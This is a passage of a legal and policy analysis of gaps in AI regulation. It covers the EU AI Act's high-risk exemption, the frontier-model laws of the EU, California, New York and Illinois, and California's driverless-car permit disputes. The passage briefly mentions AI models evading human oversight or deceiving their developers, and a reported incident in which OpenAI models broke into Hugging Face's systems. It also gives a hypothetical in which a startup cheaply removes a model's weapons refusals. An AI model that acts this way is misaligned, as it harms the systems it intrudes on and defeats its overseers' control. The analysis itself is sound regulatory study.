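| Searches CVs and websites using a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters candidates |
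| Scores or ranks applicants for a job | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |

The cases in the second and third rows are uncomfortably similar. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for engineers with five years' experience also gets a shortlist, and doesn't see the applicants missing from it either. The Commission's high-risk example involves a tool that interprets information from many sources, which may justify the different result. But the draft does not explain when a more capable search function starts to filter candidates, so a provider could misclassify its system in good faith.

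The company might instead sell the extractor and the scorer as two products and claim the exemption for the extractor. The Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals. A component can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not contribute to such decisions. This test requires no proof of motive, like the EU court's approach to the Madrid ring road.

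These answers are provisional. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### Self-assessment and the public register

A provider can use the exemption without anyone's approval. Before releasing the system, the provider must write down the system's intended purpose, why that use is on the list of high-risk uses, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must give this assessment to the authorities if they ask, and must register the system in an EU database.

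In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators kept the duty in the adopted version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026. They called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but no longer required the entry to include a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption or a list of the countries where the system was available.

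The public entry will still show the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the condition applies. For the CV company, it might read "organises applications; preparatory task", and a reader couldn't tell whether the software also scores people. The deletion saves providers very little, because they still have to write the full reasons for their own files. But if a summary were required, providers might have filled it with boilerplate, like the sentence the US Justice Department used 32 times.

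The register also has a gap that predates the Omnibus. Claiming the exemption means conceding that the use is on the list, but a provider that decides its use was never on the list does not have to register the system or record its reasoning under Article 6. A company trying to avoid attention would therefore do better to argue that its tool does not "filter" applications than to claim the exemption. Similarly, US agencies tended to declare systems not high-impact rather than seek waivers.

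National authorities can re-examine a classification and order a provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also impose a penalty if they find the provider misclassified a system to circumvent those rules. That intent is hard to prove, but authorities can order compliance without proving it. A more immediate difficulty is that the authorities may not be ready to check classifications. Legislators cited delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

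### Later dates and older systems

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Late guidance contributed to the delay. The Commission was due to publish its classification guidelines by February 2, 2026, but did not publish the draft until May 19. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses had joined calls for a two-year pause. The consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

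The new dates also enlarge an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that this exemption covers the type and model, not just each copy already sold. If the CV company lawfully sells one copy of its ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches the same product in January 2028 has to meet them from the start.

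The rule has some justification, because companies designed their products under the old law and customers depend on them. AI software also changes often, so many products may lose the exemption fairly soon. But the rule rewards a provider for releasing a system before the deadline and then leaving its design unchanged, even if a redesign would make it less biased. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

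The Omnibus narrowed the product route too. AI used only for convenience, performance or other functions unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component. If its failure would endanger people's health and safety, however, it still counts, whatever the provider calls it. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028, so machinery will move from one review regime to another if the Commission finishes on time.

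### How consistently people classify systems

For *AI Act* (2023), the German organisation appliedAI, which helps companies adopt AI, tested drafts of the law on AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been between 18% and 58%. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) lists 106 systems, which means about 42 were unclear.

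Those results are of little use for assessing Article 6(3), because the appliedAI Institute did not consider the exemption in its 2023 analysis. The systems came mainly from industry, and the classification of some was unclear only because the available descriptions lacked detail. A provider would know more about its own product, but would also have a reason to prefer that it not be classified as high-risk.

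The final Act may be easier to apply. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German startups, using legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. It reached no conclusion for 69 startups (11%) and classified 142 of the other 559 (25%) as high-risk. The high-risk share of the whole sample would be 23% if none of the unclear cases were high-risk and 34% if all of them were. That range is much narrower than in 2023, but the two samples are too different to show how much of the improvement came from clearer law.

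Neither figure measures whether two people would independently reach the same answer. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that computer scientists and lawyers each spotted some high-risk cases that the other group missed. A small company with neither kind of expert could easily overlook a duty under the Act.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a newer test in which five experts checked the output of a tool that reads a system's documentation and identifies the system's duties under the Act. All five agreed with the tool that a hiring system was high-risk. The tool also classified a segmentation system as high-risk. Three experts agreed, one thought the Act prohibited the system, and one could not tell. Two of the five commented that the documentation alone did not support the biometric rule on which this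 classification depended.

Five people and two systems are too few to establish a rate of disagreement, and seeing the tool's answer may have influenced the experts. Still, the pattern is plausible, because hiring software is an obvious case, while classifying the second system depended on facts missing from its documents. An authority that checks an exemption by reading only the provider's file will have the same problem.

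### What the exemption saves and what it risks

Without Article 6(3), providers of some trivial tools would face the full high-risk requirements because the tools are used in a sensitive field. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews, confirms a lawyer's bar membership or acknowledges applications by email. Meeting the requirements would probably hurt small providers most, since they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

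The main objection to the exemption is that providers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. As with New York City's hiring law, an authority may not look at a provider's file until somebody complains, and rejected applicants may not know software was involved.

Even so, the Act leaves a self-interested provider less room than the US "principal basis" test. The hypothetical benefits agency could not use the EU exemption by arguing that its fraud-ranking system decides nothing, because the system predicts how likely each claimant is to be cheating, which is profiling. The agency would have to argue instead that choosing which claims to investigate is not "evaluating eligibility" for benefits, so the system was never on the list of high-risk uses. If the authorities accepted that, the agency would not even have to register the system.

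## Frontier AI laws in force: which models and uses they miss

Legislators can't easily sort general-purpose AI models by purpose, as the EU does with hiring and policing tools, because the same model can draft a school newsletter for one customer and look for flaws in a bank's software for another. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, instead rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*, they use compute because it is easy to count and hard to fake.

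The EU, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. Legislators deliberately excluded some models and uses, while others fall outside the laws because of how the definitions interact.

### What the four laws cover

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, lists the extra duties as adversarial testing (attacking the model to find its weaknesses), incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity.

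These rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Dipshan's *‘General Purpose’ AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, order corrections and withdraw a model from the EU market, according to compliancehub.wiki.

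California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

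New York and Illinois copied both thresholds. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions "materially identical", so a developer covered in one state will usually be covered in the others if it operates there.

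| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | Over 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue trigger for the main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | No | No | Yearly, on compliance |
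| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start of main duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028; registration a year earlier |

In all three states the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The penalties differ far more than the thresholds. Under the EU maximum given in AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*, a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. A first violation in any of the three states would cost a company of similar size at most $1 million, about 0.01% of its revenue. Reputation may matter more than the fine to a company that sells to banks and governments.

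### Which of them require a review

The EU requires a review of models that pose systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model and assess and reduce the risks. It does most of this work itself, as providers of high-risk systems do.

The three states require something weaker. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of any risk assessments it did under the framework, including the results.

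The company therefore chooses what to test and what result is good enough. The state can penalize it for breaking its own plan, leaving out a required topic or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But a company that plans a few easy tests and performs them has probably complied. None of the three laws lets an official block a release because a model is dangerous. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model until they file a disclosure statement, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

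AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this design, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A company must publish and justify any material change to its plan within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken the plan quietly. But New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that disclosure works poorly when nobody checks what companies disclose.

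Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the company "has substantially complied" with the section on frameworks. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company can require that this be done on its premises.

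This is an audit of compliance, so the auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe or the plan is good. The audit may go further, though, because the same section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks for such statements would have to compare the company's published safety claims with its test results. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

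The state laws also cover a narrow set of harms. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded human control. A chatbot that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations would not meet this definition.

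### Capable models below the compute threshold

The states' compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's 10^25. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to Rijo. Far fewer were above 10^26, so most of the 33 reached the EU's threshold but not the states'.

A developer cannot stay under the states' computation threshold by training in stages, because all three states add the computation from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) and "other material modifications" to that of the first run. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on an initial run and 4 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is covered.

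Distilled models are harder to cover. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and then 2 × 10^25 to distill it into a small one. The small model's training compute is a fifth of the threshold. A regulator might argue that the large model's training should count too, but that argument would probably fail because the small model is a new model rather than a modification of the old one.

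The company would still be a frontier developer because of its large model, but it would not need to publish a transparency report on the small one or report incidents involving it. California and Illinois only "encourage" developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. A second company that distilled a model from outputs it had bought might have no duties. The importance of this gap depends on how much dangerous ability survives distillation, which a count of operations can't measure.

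A model can also become more capable by computing for longer on each question. The state definitions count only the computation used in training, so no amount of this later computation counts. Adding the two together would be an awkward way to close the gap, because the total would grow with the number of customers and how long they chose to run the model. A popular and fairly harmless model might exceed the threshold while a dangerous one with few users stayed below it.

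The gap is smaller in the EU because the 10^25 threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office to a risky model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data toward the total. The computation used to produce a large model's outputs for distillation should therefore count, although the recital does not mention the computation used to train the large model. The main weakness is that somebody has to notice the model, because a developer below the threshold has little reason to volunteer that its model qualifies for designation.

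The Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether people outside the developer could verify that a model is covered. This requirement favors compute over vaguer tests of capability, though outsiders would struggle to confirm even a compute total if the developer keeps its training records private.

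### Modified models

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^22 to remove its refusal to help with weapons. In California and New York, the result seems to be a frontier model, because the original training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer must have trained such a model and must reach the threshold with computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The startup has used only 0.01% of the threshold amount, so it is not a frontier developer.

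The original developer published a transparency report on the version it released, but it did not release the modified model. On the most natural reading, nobody has to publish anything about that model. This gap looks like an accident of two definitions that measure compute differently.

Under Illinois's slightly different wording, a frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. The state could argue that those specifications include the original training run, so the startup is covered. The startup would answer that it used very little computing power, and a court might well agree.

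The laws also give developers some discretion over when a change to their own model requires a new report. A developer must publish one for a "substantially modified version", but it decides what counts as substantial and describes its test in its framework. A company could say that only a 50% increase in training compute counts, and then make a smaller but dangerous change without a new report. This is another case of self-screening, although the public can read the company's test and criticize it.

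The EU has a more explicit rule for companies that modify another company's model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under Commission guidance from July 2025, such a company becomes the model's legal provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 5 × 10^25, or 5,000 times what the startup used, so the startup would escape these duties in the EU too.

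There is a good reason to exempt small modifications. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that build models from those that fine-tune them, integrate them into products or use them. A hospital that adapts a model to its own medical notes belongs in the second group and would gain little from repeating the original developer's tests for weapons knowledge. But the amount of computation a modification uses is a poor guide to its effect, because removing safeguards can take far less than teaching a model good medical writing.

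### Internal deployment

A developer may use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party", so no transparency report is due while a model stays in-house. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment either, a sensible exception that avoids penalizing companies that invite independent testers.

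The laws still cover internal use. A large developer's framework must cover the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safety measures before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The company must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of these risks every three months. For large developers, the gap is mostly in public disclosure, because the summaries are confidential and residents can't obtain them through public records requests.

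The states differ in how firmly they hold companies to the three-month schedule. In California, a company can specify "another reasonable schedule" and need only notify the state. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company needs the agreement of the state office that oversees the law to use a different schedule, and Illinois likewise requires its agency's agreement. No state defines "extensively". If 200 of a company's engineers used a model every day and the company treated it as an experiment, outsiders would have no way to know.

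California and Illinois protect staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Such reports may be the most likely way for misconduct inside a developer to be discovered, because employees would know about it. New York's act has no such section, although other laws may protect some of these employees.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published in the legal affairs publication *Lawfare*, argues that unreleased models can fall under the EU's rules too, so companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. Andrš starts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš adds that the issue matters most if AI systems start building their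 own successors, since much of that work would happen before any release.

The usual view is that the EU's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act excludes research and testing before then. But the recitals give Andrš's conclusion some support. One recital exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

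A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial product might well be essential to that product, but one that only runs experiments probably would not be, unless it harmed outsiders. A recital can't create a duty that isn't in the Act's articles, so the EU gap will remain uncertain until the Commission or a court addresses it.

The incident also shows how narrowly the states define a reportable event. A developer must report a break-in carried out by its model only if it involved death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

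### Developers under the revenue line

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has only light duties in the three states. Before releasing a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework or have to publish risk assessments, and it has to tell the state about internal use only if an incident occurs.

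Even the light duties on smaller companies are hard to enforce. In each state, the clause that sets the main penalties applies only to a "large frontier developer". A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under that clause and would have to find another law to use.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford to build. A startup could have $20 million in sales, raise $3 billion from investors and spend most of it training a very capable model. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grew from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 would not be "large" until January 2028. New startups probably also have the fewest safety staff.

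A rich company could not get under the $500 million threshold by creating a small subsidiary, because the total includes the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its owner. The test is control rather than a percentage of shares, which makes it harder to repeat the British arrangement of splitting ownership of a company equally with a bank. Large investors without control do not count, but it can be difficult to tell from outside whether an investor that also supplies a startup's computers controls the startup.

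Legislators chose this gap. In its findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. The choice is defensible as long as only rich companies can train the most capable models, because almost every developer above 10^26 FLOP would then be large anyway. Both gaps become more serious if distillation lets a small company match a frontier model cheaply, because that company will fall below both the compute threshold and the size threshold.

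The EU sets no revenue threshold for these duties, and its rules apply wherever the developer is headquartered. New York's law also exempts accredited universities doing academic research and a public research consortium. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a model built for a federal agency could be partly exempt.

### The unpublished federal framework

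The US has no federal statute like these. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary check on new models before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a developer can give the government up to 30 days to assess a "covered frontier model" before sharing it with trusted partners, down from 90 days in a draft of the order. Officials use classified benchmark tests to decide which models are covered.

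The order states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). By its text, the order does not make review mandatory, so a company that declines to take part avoids no legal duty.

The advocacy group argues that the program is voluntary "in name only", because the government used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University calls the program a system of soft compliance, in which companies can hardly refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security. If they are right, the program's scope matters almost as much as a law's would, and a company that falls outside it gains an advantage.

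An official said in early August that the Trump administration's AI framework was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). More than a dozen companies discussed it at the White House on August 4. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that only those companies would receive the details. It also reports that the threshold is based on a model's ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The framework might therefore not cover a model whose main danger is that it could help make a biological weapon.

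One part of the plan's scope became known when Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that it would leave out open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Officials told companies this was the position for now. The exemption is odd on safety grounds, since a developer can withdraw a closed model after discovering a flaw but can't recall copies of an open one.

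Exempting open models has a practical justification: the best-known ones come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. This does not explain why American developers of open models should also be exempt.

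One advantage of secrecy for a regulator is that developers can't design a model to stay just below a threshold they don't know. That advantage mostly disappears if the largest companies have seen the details and only their smaller rivals, researchers and the public have not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this point about rivals and reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked for publication. The government could publish the categories of model that it covers and exempts while keeping its test questions classified.

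CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so those two pieces are not independent criticisms, but no one disputes that the framework was unpublished. Whether the White House has released it since then is unconfirmed. Without a published framework, an outsider who learns that a new model went without a federal check can't tell whether the model was exempt, fell below the threshold or came from a company that declined.

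## Company cases: driverless cars and new models

Since 2014, California has required companies to get a permit before testing driverless cars on public roads. Uber and Tesla each argued that their cars did not need one because a person had to watch the road. The state rejected Uber's argument within days but accepted Tesla's for years. AI developers have since made similar arguments about new models, though until 2026 these concerned only the developers' voluntary promises.

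### Uber's week without a permit

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with a trained operator behind the wheel. Twenty companies already had testing permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but Uber had not applied for one.

A permit cost $150 and required proof of insurance, according to *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco* (2016), an Associated Press story. In a statement reproduced in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber's driverless cars' registrations* (2016), the DMV said it could issue one within 72 hours of receiving a complete application. The larger burden came afterwards, when permit holders had to train their test drivers and report both collisions and cases where a driver had to switch off the technology for safety reasons.

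The statute, as published by LegiScan, defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The definition excludes driver assistance, such as lane keeping, that cannot drive a car without a person's control or monitoring. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's project, argued that Uber's cars were not autonomous because they still needed constant monitoring. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he added that Tesla's Autopilot worked the same way and that thousands of local drivers used it without a permit.

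The DMV replied on the day of the launch that the service was illegal. Two days later, Neri and Tigno (2016), writing for the state's attorney general in *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, threatened to seek a court order. On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). In March 2017 Uber obtained a California permit for two cars and 48 backup drivers, according to KTVU's *Uber self-driving cars to return to California streets* (2017). Because Uber backed down, no court ruled on the definition.

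Uber's reading fits the words of the definition but would have made the permit requirement pointless. Companies test these cars because the cars can't yet drive reliably on their own, and the same statute requires a person to monitor each test. If needing a monitor took a car out of scope, no test car would have needed a permit. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who followed the drafting of the statute, makes this argument in Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016) and calls Uber's position "textually plausible but contextually untenable". He had discussed the same loophole in 2012, while legislators were still writing the law.

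Uber's better argument was its comparison with Tesla. Levandowski said the DMV had never explained how the two companies' technologies differed. Smith's answer relied on how the companies described their cars and what the cars were used for, not on the technology. Uber called its cars self-driving and put them on the road to develop them, while Tesla's customers mainly used theirs to get somewhere.

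Uber may have taken the risk to keep its safety data private or to set a precedent, since the $150 fee was too small to explain it. But Levandowski denied looking for a loophole and called the dispute a matter of principle. Uber also argued its case publicly and had demonstrated the cars to officials, so it wasn't hiding them.

### Tesla's driver-assistance label

Engineers grade driving automation using levels set by SAE, a standards body. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it constantly. At Level 3 and above, the software does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. California treats Level 3 and above as autonomous.

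Tesla classifies its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software as Level 2. It told the DMV that the software's city driving feature would "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", according to Muscle Cars & Trucks' *Surprise, Tesla Admits Full Self-Driving Beta Is Not Full Self-Driving At All*. The DMV agreed that FSD was outside the testing program because a human driver still had to monitor it, although it had rejected the same argument from Uber.

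| | Uber, December 2016 | Tesla's FSD, early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitored the car | A trained operator | A customer who had paid for the software |
| What the company called it | "Self-driving" | "Full Self-Driving" |
| Main reason for the trip | Testing the technology | Usually the owner's own journey |
| DMV's position | Autonomous, so it needed a permit | Driver assistance, but under reconsideration |

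The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering how it classified the company's cars. Claims Journal (2022) explains that if the DMV had reclassified them, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on a public road, even those under manual control. The state publishes those reports. Tesla had 32 vehicles registered with the DMV but routinely reported few or no autonomous miles, according to TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. Meanwhile, its customers were trying unfinished "beta" versions of FSD on ordinary roads.

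In Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's FSD*, Smith argues that the rules cover FSD too. The software can drive a car without monitoring, he says, but can't yet do so safely, which is why Tesla needed both the drivers and the tests. His earlier distinction between the companies had also weakened, because Tesla now used the words "self-driving" and was developing the software on public roads.

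Tesla's reading is still stronger than Uber's. The statute explicitly excludes driver assistance, and many owners bought FSD as a finished convenience feature. Under Tesla's reading, the permit rule would also still apply widely, including to every company that tests with its own drivers. Its weakness is that a customer supervising unfinished software may create at least as much risk as a trained operator doing so, and Tesla has far more customers than Uber had test cars.

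### The ride service and the advertising case

Tesla also uses FSD to carry paying passengers in California, with an employee or contractor driving. It runs the service on the kind of charter permit limousine companies hold, so it avoids the safety reports that driverless taxi companies such as Waymo must file, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). EVXL also reports that Tesla has not applied to the DMV for an autonomous vehicle permit, although Fortune listed it as a testing permit holder in 2017.

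Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, to require quarterly reports from companies that carry passengers with Level 2 software. Tesla (2025) objected that this would confuse two technologies, produce a lot of data of little value and discourage companies from using software that prevents crashes. It added that federal regulators already collect reports of serious Level 2 crashes, including those that kill someone or set off an airbag. Tesla would accept rules on driver training and on telling passengers about the software.

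The federal reports weaken the case for extra crash reporting, but Waymo's proposal also covered miles driven and the details of each trip, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. In its filing, Tesla claims that drivers using FSD are seven times less likely to have an accident, citing its own safety report. Better data would let others check that claim. Tesla had also told the commission that almost all of these rides used FSD at some point, according to Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025), so the software was central to the service.

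Uber, which had compared its own cars to Autopilot in 2016, asked the commission for a clear line between driver assistance and autonomous vehicles, including rules on how companies describe them. Tesla replied that existing advertising law was enough.

A month later the DMV applied that law to Tesla. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV) announced that Tesla's advertising of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) had been misleading. The decision supports Tesla's classification of its cars as not autonomous, because otherwise the advertisements would not have been false. Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name FSD, and it avoided a halt to its California sales (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla dropped the name in Europe in October 2026 after German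 objections and now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving there.

A company can therefore gain by telling customers that a product is nearly autonomous while telling regulators that it only assists the driver. The advertising case penalized Tesla's description to customers, but it did not give the state any of the safety data that Tesla had been able to withhold because of its description to regulators.

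### California's 2026 definition

California's DMV finalized new rules on April 28, 2026. Under its *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7*, whether a car counts as an autonomous test vehicle does not depend on whether a person is on board to monitor it, so Uber's argument would fail on the text alone. The definition also includes cars "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. The DMV can classify a car using any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, and does not have to accept the manufacturer's label.

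The new wording might cover FSD. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only within its Robotaxi service zones. The DMV could cite that plan as evidence of Tesla's goal. Tesla could answer that the software it sells today is designed to be supervised and that the unsupervised version will be a different product. It could also point to another sentence in the same definition, which says an autonomous vehicle "is capable of" operating without monitoring.

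The California DMV removed the exclusion for driver assistance from its regulation (*Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.7*, 2025), but only the legislature can remove it from the statute. Tesla's Full Self-Driving was still a Level 2 driver-assistance system in August 2026, when some owners were using it for 95% of their trips (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026).

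The new rules also changed what a company avoids by staying out of scope. Permit holders no longer report every time a driver switches off the software. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that drivers often do this for routine reasons, so the counts were a poor measure of safety. Companies now file monthly reports of test drivers taking over because the system failed. They must also describe their "safety case", a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Meeting these requirements takes much more work than the $150 application of 2016, so a company now has more reason to prefer the Level 2 label. The ride service's position did not change, because the DMV's rules left the utilities commission's requirements as they were, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

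### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

No comparable permit existed for AI developers in 2025. OpenAI, Google and other companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. The next two disputes were about voluntary commitments of this kind rather than legal requirements.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said none was due because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models, so the description was reasonable. But the 2023 promise covered models more powerful than the industry frontier, and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 probably needed a report if the comparison was with the models of 2023, but probably not if the frontier moved as models improved, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide which reading applied.

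Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. In the meantime, members of the public could use the model, which Google was promoting as its most intelligent. An early release can reveal faults that a company's own tests miss, but the risk depended on what the model could do and who could use it, and the label changed neither. The argument for treating experimental releases differently resembles the exemption for pilots in US federal policy, except that federal pilots must be limited in scale and duration.

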